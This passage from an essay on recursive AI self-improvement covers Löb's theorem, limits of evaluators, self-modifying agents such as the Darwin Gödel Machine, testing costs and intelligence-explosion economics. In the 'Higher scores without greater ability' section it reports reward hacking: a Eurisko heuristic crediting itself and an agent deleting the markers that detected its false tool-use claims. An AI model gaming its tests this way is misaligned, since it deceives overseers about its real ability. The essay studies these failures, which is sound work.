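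The proof of the theorem uses a sentence, S, that is equivalent to "if S has a proof, then X is true". Assume that P can prove Prov(X) → X, and suppose that S has a proof. Then P can prove "if S has a proof, then X is true", and it can also prove that S has a proof, by checking it. Together these give a proof of X, so by the assumption X is true. P has now shown that if S has a proof, X is true. This is equivalent to S, so S has a proof, and X follows.

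A program can still trust a successor that reasons from weaker axioms, if its own axioms are strong enough to show that the weaker ones are reliable. That successor could then approve one with even weaker axioms. But each generation would be able to prove less than the one before, whereas a seed AI is meant to become more capable.

Several people have proposed ways round this. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions of an endless sequence of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. Nik Weaver discusses these constructions in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) and suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a program that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts it may rewrite. The fixed core from the previous section would then protect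 the program's reasoning as well as its goal.

Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the problem to three common assumptions about knowledge: that an agent knows the consequences of what it knows, that it knows what it knows, and that it knows whatever its logic proves. These assumptions make several standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent when self-referential sentences are added. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the inconsistency.

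P could also give up certainty. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a partial workaround called probabilistic reflection, in which a system assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. The paper itself proposes that a system trust its successor approximately, and only over a limited number of steps.

These proposals mostly concern a successor that reasons much like its maker. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder version of the problem, in which an AI system must build a successor that is more intelligent than itself but still trustworthy. A seed AI would face this version repeatedly.

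The Löb difficulty affects only a system that requires a general proof that its successor's reasoning is sound. If P can show that P′ does exactly what P would have done, only faster, P may not need that proof. A system that relies on tests avoids the difficulty but has no guarantee about its successor.

### What no automatic evaluator can do

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic evaluator can accept every real improvement and nothing else for all programs. Suppose one could, and that it always reached a verdict. Let P be a program that fails at its task. Someone could then write a program Q that runs the evaluator on the proposal to replace P with Q, then fails at the task if the evaluator accepts the proposal and succeeds if the evaluator rejects it. The evaluator would therefore be wrong about Q in both cases.

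Making the evaluator random doesn't help if its chance of error is bounded. Hiding it makes Q harder to write, but a suitable Q still exists. An evaluator can have only one of the two guarantees. A Gödel machine never accepts a harmful change if its axioms are true, but Moser and colleagues show that an evaluator of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements. To prove that Q improves on P, the evaluator must prove that P fails. Some programs fail by running forever, and no fixed set of axioms is enough to prove this in every case.

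These results concern the worst case, and P might never encounter a program like Q. They also assume that programs can run without limit. If the evaluator runs each program for at most T steps and considers a fixed number of candidates, it can determine exactly which of them score higher within T steps. Q can no longer make the evaluator wrong, because Q would need more than T steps to run the whole evaluator. Practical tests already work this way. An evaluator can therefore be completely right about the score, and the remaining problem is whether the score reflects ability.

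### Systems that changed their own programs

Lenat's Eurisko, from around 1980, is the best-known early system that tested changes to itself. It held heuristics, or rules of thumb, each with a numerical rating of its worth. Since Eurisko represented its heuristics in the same form as everything else it worked on, some heuristics could create and alter others. Lenat supplied the first heuristics and removed poor results as it ran. He had no benchmark for comparing its performance before and after it changed itself. Its most famous success was designing fleets that won a tournament of the space-battle game Traveller in 1981 and again in 1982. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and Eurisko the rest, so this was at most a weak case of recursive self-improvement.

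Eric Zelikman and colleagues took up the idea with language models in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023). They began with a short program, I₀, called the seed improver. It takes a solution to some task and a utility function that scores solutions, and it asks a language model, L, for something better. The improver is also a program, so it can work on itself. Each version comes from the one before:

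Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L),

where û measures how well an improver improves solutions to ordinary tasks. STOP could rewrite the whole improver, but it could not alter the language model or û. With GPT-4 as the model, later improvers did better on average than the seed. With the weaker GPT-3.5 they did worse. The same loop could therefore go up or down, depending on a part that it had no power to change.

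The Darwin Gödel Machine also replaces proof with testing, but it keeps many versions instead of one. It starts with a single coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new agent on 10 tasks. If the agent can still edit code, the system tests it on 50 more, and the best agents are tested on 200 in total. The system keeps every agent that can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

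The agents could change their tools, prompts and order of work, but not the language model, the tests, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. The best agents had given themselves finer control over editing files. They also made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose the best one.

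The rise on SWE-bench is too large to be chance, because with 200 tasks the standard error of a score near 50% is only about 3.5 percentage points. But picking the top scorer from a large group favours lucky agents as well as good ones. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that the system used to compare agents, the best score rose 24 points, from 14% to 38%. On the full benchmark the gain was 16.5 points, nearly a third less. The SWE-bench result also comes from a subset of the tasks, so the gain might be smaller on the full benchmark there too.

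SWE-bench has since lost much of its standing. The experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a version that people had checked for unsolvable tasks. Epoch AI, in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), rates it "Flawed". OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests would probably lower the scores of both the first agent and the last, so they don't explain the rise. The model's training doesn't explain it by itself either, since every agent used the same model, though better tools might have helped the model use what it remembered. The 50% score is therefore a poor measure of the final agent's ability, but the improvement was probably real.

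Tasks that played no part in the search provide better evidence. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the original's 20%. Zhang and colleagues also put different language models into the scaffold that had evolved on SWE-bench. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the original scaffold. With o3-mini, it scored 33%, compared with 23% for the original.

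Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never modified others. This version did well at first, but its gains soon tapered off. This is the experiment's most direct evidence for recursion, because it suggests that better agents were also better at making changes. The original agent was deliberately simple, though, and some of its shortcomings were easy to fix. The full run took about two weeks, and they leave open whether a longer one would have kept improving.

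The Darwin Gödel Machine treats a high score on coding tasks as a sign that an agent will be good at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), found that an agent's score often doesn't match its ability to improve itself. Even in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, the line of agents that led to the winner included two that scored lower than their parents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants, so an agent with a mediocre score gets more chances to modify itself if its descendants do well. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it changed only the scaffold, but it scored higher on both benchmarks while using less computing.

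Other systems have loosened some of the restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Gödel Agent and a later system called Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

### A system that changed a model

None of these language-model systems altered its model's weights, but *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one that did. The system ran the later stage of training on a language model with 30 billion weights, from Nvidia's Nemotron series, for a public competition in solving logic puzzles. AI agents made the decisions for four rounds over several weeks, without human intervention.

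In each round, eight identical agents started from the same human-written training program. Seven tried different changes, such as a new mixture of training data or a new schedule. The eighth trained the model with the program unchanged, to show how much the results varied by chance. Another agent used the results to rewrite the instructions for the next round. The agents could change the data and the training recipe, but not the starting model, the tests or the highest-level rules. An earlier design, in which specialised agents built on each other's unfinished work, failed because unnoticed variations accumulated.

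The table gives the scores Shi and colleagues report for each round. The internal score comes from the system's own tests, and the leaderboard score from the competition.

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (human-written recipe) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final model ranked 8th of about 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026, when the best human entry scored 0.87. Some of the gain came from a change that its operators would not have expected to work. According to A-EVO Lab's *Autonomous research at frontier scale*, the agents raised one subject's share of the training data from 5.9% to 11.1%, and the model improved, although conventional wisdom was that this would make it worse at other subjects.

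This result comes from one model and one benchmark, and nobody has repeated it. The agents looked at the leaderboard after every round, so the test was not completely fresh. The last step, from 0.85 to 0.86, is too small to mean much. The system has also trained Nemotron models with 120 and 550 billion weights, but there are no human results to compare those with.

The loop is incomplete as self-improvement because the agents improved a model that solves puzzles, and the procedure doesn't use that model to run the next round. Even if it did, training the model on puzzles might not make it a better researcher. *RSI-Prime* (2026) describes an attempt to complete the loop by using full records of agents training models to make the agents better at that task.

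### The cost of a reliable test

Large improvements are easy to detect, but a system that has already made the easy changes must look for small ones. Suppose P succeeds at 50% of its tasks and P′ at 52%. P wants to find this out by running each version on its own random sample of tasks. It will accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none (the significance level), and it wants an 80% chance of detecting the real difference (the power). The number of tasks it needs for each version is

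n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for the chosen significance and power. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.52, this gives about 7.85 × 0.4996 / 0.0004, or 9,800 tasks. If each task took ten minutes, one machine would need about four and a half months to test both versions.

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the number of tasks needed. To detect a rise from 50% to 51%, P would need about 39,000 tasks for each version. With the 200 tasks that the Darwin Gödel Machine used for its best agents, P could reliably detect only a rise of about 14 points by the same standard. With all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, it could detect a rise of about 9 points. A system with tests of this size can't tell most small improvements from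 changes that make it slightly worse.

P can use fewer tasks if it gives both versions the same ones, because the comparison then depends only on tasks that one version solves and the other doesn't. If the results differ on 10% of tasks, about 2,000 tasks are enough. The reduction is smaller when results vary a lot from one attempt to the next, as they tend to with language models.

The more changes P tests, the more it is likely to misjudge by chance. If P tried 80 changes that made no difference, the 5% standard would still lead it to judge about two of them better and two worse. P could use a stricter standard or retest the changes that seemed better, but both require more tasks.

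Changes to a model take still more computation to test. If random variation gives models trained with the same recipe different scores, testing one model from each recipe on more tasks won't show which recipe is better, so P has to repeat the training. This may take minutes for a very small model, but in the A-Evolve-Training experiment each repeat was a full training run on a cluster of processors. By the second round, random variation was already large enough to hide small gains.

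### Higher scores without greater ability

A bigger test doesn't help if changes raise the score more than they improve the ability it is meant to measure. Eurisko credited heuristics that contributed to valuable discoveries, and Lenat found that one had gained a very high worth by adding its name to the list of contributors to other heuristics' discoveries. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a similar case when its makers used it to reduce hallucination, because the language model sometimes claimed to have used a tool it had not used. One agent got a high score by removing the markers that the test relied on to detect these false claims.

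Preventing a program from reading or changing its evaluator is a precaution against cheating, but hiding the evaluator may also slow the program's progress. In the STOP experiments, the model produced fewer substantial improvements when it was given an English description of the utility function instead of its source code. Hiding the evaluator also may not work for long, because a program that sees which of its changes succeed can learn to predict which changes the evaluator will accept.

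A score can also mislead without any cheating. Moser and colleagues construct an example in which a time limit is enough to cause this. Suppose P can solve ten tasks, but too slowly to finish any of them within the limit, so it scores 0. The first change makes it fast enough at one task but unable to solve another, so its score rises to 1 while the number of tasks it can solve falls to nine. After five such changes, it scores 5 but can solve only five tasks. The evaluator accepted every change because the score rose each time, and it measured those scores correctly.

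The proposed remedy is to test most changes with a short time limit and occasionally repeat the test with a much longer one, which would reveal the lost abilities. It is unclear how well this works against a program that adapts to the schedule.

Another remedy is to keep some tasks separate. *HarnessEvolve* (2026), a system for improving scaffolds, divides its tasks into training, validation and test sets. One agent proposes changes after studying failures, another checks their quality and performance before accepting them, and the test set measures the accuracy of the final result. This makes it harder for the system to succeed by memorising answers, although the validation tasks still become a less reliable test each time they affect a decision.

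Choosing well among changes may be harder than proposing them. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used public trading data to study agents that learn by writing themselves notes and skills. They kept the underlying model fixed and tested the agents at intervals on new episodes. The agents often produced changes that would have helped a lot on those episodes, but the changes they kept consistently helped less. These agents would have gained more from getting better at evaluating changes than from getting better at proposing them.

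The system could also improve its own evaluator. *EvoTrainer* (2026) describes a training system that revises its measurements and diagnostic tools when the existing ones prove inadequate. But the system then needs some way to tell whether the new measurements are better.

A-Evolve-Training could compare its internal score with the competition's leaderboard. In the third round, its agents raised the internal score from 0.84 to 0.93, largely by training on equation puzzles, which had looked like the model's weakest subject. The leaderboard score rose by only 0.01. When the agents gave equation puzzles less weight, the internal score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. The system concluded that the internal score was no longer a good guide, and for the fourth round it requested changes that might lower that score but raise the leaderboard score. It could find this fault in its own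 evaluator because the competition's organisers had provided a second one that it could not change.

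## When would self-improvement compound, and when would it stall?

A program could judge every change to itself correctly and still stop improving. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next one, but also uses up one of the easier ideas. Progress speeds up if the first effect is stronger and slows down if the second is. Chalmers's proportionality thesis amounts to assuming that the second effect is never stronger.

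### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that whether self-improvement compounds depends on what he called the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI that has become more capable can use its added ability to make itself faster, larger or better designed. The return is how much more ability it gains by doing so.

He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in December 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split more atoms, and k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. While k was below 1, the neutron level rose each time the operators pulled the control rod further out, then levelled off. At k = 1.0006, it kept doubling every two minutes. It was this slow only because some neutrons were released later, as fission products decayed.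 If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as how much each round adds. An AI system might rewrite its scaffold in minutes, but training a new model can take months.

Self-improvement stalls if it yields too little for the work put in. Suppose all improvement is like a search that needs exponentially more computing for steady gains, so an AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gains only log(w) units. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, it gains 6.908 units. If it adds these to its work and tries again, it gains 6.915, and the gain hardly changes in later rounds.

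The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008, thought that progress comes from many small innovations spread across an economy. Yudkowsky's summary of this view, which he says Hanson has not confirmed, starts from the world economy's roughly exponential growth over many decades. This growth corresponds to a return slightly above 1, in a world full of clever people who already reinvest their discoveries. On this view, a new AI would be one contributor among billions, and would gain far more from everyone else's work than from changes to itself. Growth would speed up gradually as AI labour became cheaper. It could still become very fast, since Hanson predicted that the economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double.

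Yudkowsky expected a return well above 1, based partly on evidence from human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so intelligence does not seem to have become exponentially harder to increase. He admitted that this was a drastic simplification. He also thought an AI's growth should be much steeper than the economy's, because an AI, unlike people, could use its discoveries to improve its own design.

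The evolutionary evidence is weak, because natural selection and engineering produce improvements in different ways and may not find the same ones easy. But Hanson's premise that a single AI would be insignificant has become less secure. A company can run a huge number of copies of its best model, and together they might do a large share of the world's AI research. However, the methods behind that model came from thousands of researchers at many institutions, much as Hanson would expect.

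Yudkowsky wanted both sides to write down their curves so that the curves could be tested against evidence. Economists have since done some of this for AI software.

### A model of software progress

Suppose a fixed set of computers can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and that two papers contain enough new ideas to double the efficiency of its software. After two months, the same computers can run two researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses this example to compare two cases. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and then 4.5 months. If each needs one and a half times as many, they take 2 months, 1.5 months and then about 1.1. Ideas get harder to find in both cases,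 but progress accelerates only in the second, because the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

The standard model expresses the same contest in an equation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take it from a 1995 theory of economic growth by Charles Jones. Let S be software efficiency, which doubles when software can do the same job with half the computing. By one measure, the computing needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so S rose 700-fold. The growth rate of S is

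g = θ·E^λ·S^(−β),

where E is research effort and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ determines how much extra effort helps. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes software grow only about 1.5 times as fast, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β determines how quickly ideas become harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of S cuts its growth rate by about 29% if research effort stays the same.

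As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as laboratories can hire them. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, E rises in proportion to S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same machines run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing E with S (and absorbing the constant into θ) gives

g = θ·S^(λ−β).

Each doubling of S then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Doublings get shorter if λ is greater than β, that is, if the returns parameter r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r is exactly 1, software efficiency grows exponentially.

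This example assumes that λ = 0.6 and that the first doubling takes 30 days. With β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last. With β = 0.75, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the last.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 28 days | 33 days |
| Tenth doubling | 16 days | 76 days |
| Twentieth doubling | 8 days | 216 days |
| Time for the first twenty | 11 months | just over 5 years |

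The two cases look almost the same for the first few doublings, so an observer with noisy measurements might not be able to tell them apart until software had already improved many times over. Software can also improve quite fast before progress stalls. Forethought works out a case with r = 0.7, assuming λ = 1. The first doubling takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in less than a year.

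When r is above 1, the equation gives infinite growth in a finite time. In the first case, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and S becomes infinite after 448 days, the sum of all the doubling times. This can't literally happen. If training a model takes 10²⁶ operations at the start, the same training would take less than one operation after 87 doublings, about a day before the 448 days are up.

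The equation goes wrong because it treats λ and β as constants. A fixed set of computers can do only so much, however good the software is, so r must fall towards zero as software approaches that limit. Growth would slow sooner if the predicted time for a doubling became shorter than the experiments needed to achieve it. The equation is useful only until growth reaches these limits, and nobody knows how far off they are. Forethought thinks they could be far off, partly because training an AI system able to do all AI research would probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood.

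### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from past human research, before AI takes over the work. If software has improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency grew by 40% a year and effort by 20%, r would be about 2.

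Forethought collected the estimates below. Most come from Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field or a similar quantity.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

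The range for computer vision runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The last figure, 4, is the roughest. It comes from dividing the typical algorithm family's 28% annual efficiency gain on large problems by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year. Close to half of these families hardly improved at all, so even a good average might be a poor guide to any one family.

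Forethought relied mostly on the figure for computer vision, then adjusted it. Better training methods multiply the gains from better scaffolds and from running models faster, which could double r. New abilities, which efficiency measures mostly leave out, could double it again. These adjustments gave a range of about 1 to 4. But all the historical data come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger computers. Forethought therefore lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 for a process on fixed hardware.

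The adjustments are guesses, and they are about as large as the differences between the original estimates. The final range is also centered near 1 (exactly at 1 on a ratio scale), so we can't tell from it whether progress would speed up or slow down.

Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1. They used an estimate that the efficiency of training language models triples each year, and assumed that research effort also triples, since laboratory staff grew two- to threefold a year and the world's supply of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. The result depends heavily on the efficiency estimate. Another estimate they cite is that efficiency rises tenfold a year when every part of the process is included, which would give r = 2.1. A third is that it rises only 1.5-fold a year for small models, which would give r = 0.4.

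The two sets of estimates also measure research effort differently. Forethought mostly counts people, whereas Cunningham and colleagues also include the computing that researchers use for experiments. If effort includes computing, an r of 1 would not be enough to keep growth constant on fixed hardware, because AI can supply more labour but not more computers.

### Is the feedback self-sustaining yet?

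The simple model applies only once AI does all the research. People still do much of it today, and for this period Cunningham and colleagues ask whether improvements in AI raise research effort enough to keep progress accelerating even if the number of people and the amount of computing stop growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The feedback is self-sustaining if

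r × a × b > 1,

where a is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point, and b is the number of points gained when software efficiency rises by a factor of 2.72 (the base of natural logarithms). From data on models of different sizes, they estimate that b is about 6.5, or 4.5 points for each doubling. With r = 1, a has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

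There is hardly any direct evidence about a. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

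Even 9% is probably too high as an average. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and research needs computing as well as engineers' work. But the average could hide a recent rise. If the first 8 points had added nothing and the last 8 had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those 8 would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who helped write the paper, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

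Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. A gain of 9% per point gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. Such a loop amplifies outside inputs, as Fermi's reactor did before the last pull of the control rod. If research staff and experimental computing kept growing steadily, and the strength stayed at 0.56, software would eventually improve 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as it would without the feedback. Its improvement would slow again if the outside growth stopped. A doubling in the pace of AI progress would therefore not prove that an intelligence explosion was happening.

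### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers learn what works mainly by running experiments, which require computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides the final training of its models. If an enormous number of AI researchers had to share a fixed supply of computing power, many might have nothing useful to do.

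The number of AI systems doing research could rise very suddenly. Forethought estimates that the computing power needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and perhaps millions in a few years. But if an AI system needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

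Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity function. With equal weights, it is

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing, L is research labour, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is 1, they are interchangeable. When ρ is negative, each input needs the other, and no amount of labour can push progress above a ceiling.

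If K and L both start at 1, Y is also 1. Suppose labour then increases 1,000-fold. If ρ = −1, L^ρ is 0.001. The average of 1 and 0.001 is about 0.5, and raising this to the power −1 gives about 2, so a thousand times as much labour only doubles the pace of progress. If ρ = −0.2, L^ρ is about 0.25, the average is about 0.63, and raising that to the power −5 gives about 10, so progress is about ten times as fast.

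| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour | Multiplied by, if computing then doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| −0.2 | 10.4 | 32 | 1.7 |
| −0.1 | 17.6 | 1,024 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 31.6 | none | 1.4 |

After the thousandfold increase in labour, doubling the supply of computers helps progress a great deal for any ρ in the table. When ρ is −1, it helps as much as the increase in labour did.

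A bottleneck can also reverse an acceleration well before progress reaches its ceiling. When labour and computing both equal 1, adding 1% to labour speeds up progress by 0.5%, which corresponds to λ = 0.5 in the growth model. With ρ = −0.2, adding 1% after labour has risen a thousandfold speeds up progress by only 0.2%. If β is 0.4, r falls from 1.25 to 0.5 over that rise. It drops below 1 once labour has risen about eightfold, when progress is only two and a half times as fast as at the start. After that, each gain in efficiency lowers the growth rate.

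### Which value of ρ is realistic?

The sceptical case relies on estimates from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes an Epoch AI post that uses an estimate for American manufacturing, equivalent to ρ of about −0.4. The post concludes that a software-only explosion would stall before efficiency had risen tenfold. Estimates of ρ for the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15.

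Forethought argues that ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. In the economic studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, but AIs doing research could become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. In a small survey that Forethought cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be about six times as fast if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee. Estimates of ρ over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms have time to get round bottlenecks by reorganising their work around whichever input is plentiful. AIs that think quickly might do this in days.

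Forethought also finds the low ceilings implausible. With ρ = −0.4, an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold. Yet these researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early, remove bugs before running anything, and learn from smaller models. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of these small experiments. This is a reasonable argument against using figures from factories, but Forethought's preferred ceiling is itself a judgement based on conversations with AI researchers.

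A better argument is that software progress reduces the compute each experiment needs. If software efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In effect K and L both double, so Y doubles whatever the value of ρ, and the bottleneck disappears.

It returns if the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs. These use a fixed share of a laboratory's computers, however efficient the software becomes. Forethought replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the number of such experiments anyone could run has fallen over the past ten years. If they were essential, software progress should have slowed over that period, but it did not.

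Other evidence, however, suggests that scale matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that training methods improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times a year for small ones. Some discoveries may be worth little without a larger computer to use them on. In the extreme case, once software efficiency has outpaced the amount of computing, further improvements do nothing. But researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because they expected to have them. If the supply of computing stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that suit small computers.

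The most direct attempt to measure ρ has not settled the matter. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how four AI laboratories divided their spending between staff and computing as prices changed. Computing has become much cheaper relative to wages. If laboratories needed staff and computing in fixed proportions, the staff share of their budgets should have risen. It did not, which suggests that labour and computing can replace each other. But experiments near the size of the largest models have become much more expensive. If K stands for those experiments, the same reasoning suggests that labour can't replace them. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

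A value near −1 looks too pessimistic, because it would mean that better researchers with the same computers could never do more than double the pace of progress. Anything from −0.4 to 0 still seems possible. Forethought concludes that there is a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute could rise 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware.

New models also take time to train. If each generation takes months, progress can't double every few days, however many researchers there are. Forethought's answer is to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could finish it in a third of the time and still have ten times the effective compute for the new model. An explosion would then start more slowly, but training time wouldn't necessarily prevent it. This approach gives up some capability each time and works only if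 the gains continue.

### Acceleration in only part of the work

AI is unlikely to speed up every part of AI research equally, which could produce a short burst of progress rather than a lasting acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model takes 100 hours, divided equally between two processes, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times faster reduces the total to 50.5 hours. Making it infinitely fast would save only another half hour. Some parts of the work also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, tuning it can at most double its speed.

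*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot quickly picks the apples it can reach, and giving it more time yields few more. In a METR experiment that fits this picture, an AI agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agent found the first improvements cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agent's results come from a single run, and a better agent might find harder improvements. Whether a seed AI's self-improvement compounds or stalls depends on whether its ability to find improvements grows faster than the easy ones run out.

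The improvements that AI can make are probably in areas where answers are easy to check. An AI might therefore become very good at making training more efficient without improving as much at work that has no quick test. Cunningham and colleagues show that software efficiency could then accelerate while the abilities that matter to the rest of the economy did not. They think this is the more likely kind of acceleration in the near future. The gains could still spread to other abilities. For example, an AI that was only trying to improve benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

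A laboratory can also escape a bottleneck by buying more computers. Better models bring in more money, which pays for more computing and data, which produce better models. Better chip design could strengthen this loop. The different loops add together, so acceleration could be self-sustaining even if none of them would be enough alone. If the loop through software has a strength of 0.56, the loops through the economy would have to supply the other 0.44. These are slower because chips and data centres take time to build, and investors currently pay for most of the expansion in the hope of future revenue. Hanson's economy is part of the feedback here, since the money for larger computers has to come from growth elsewhere. If AI raises output too slowly to pay for them, the size of the economy will eventually limit spending on computing.

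## What are non-von Neumann computers, and what have they achieved?

A laboratory could get more computing for its money by using a different kind of computer. When a language model writes text on a von Neumann machine, moving numbers between memory and processor usually takes more time than the arithmetic, and often more energy. Non-von Neumann computers are meant to avoid this data movement.

### The cost of moving data

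A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the simplest kind of model, every token depends on all the weights. *A3C3* (2026), a paper on designing algorithms and chips together, explains that the processor has room for only a small fraction of the weights, so for each token it fetches them all from separate memory chips and uses each one briefly.

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each and is answering one user. The processor must read 70 GB for every token, so

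tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / 70 GB.

According to Nvidia's specifications, its B200 processor can read about 8,000 GB per second from its memory, which allows at most 114 tokens per second. Each token needs about 140 billion operations, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The B200 can do about 4.5 million billion 8-bit operations per second, enough for 32,000 tokens. That is about 280 times the memory limit, so with one user the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

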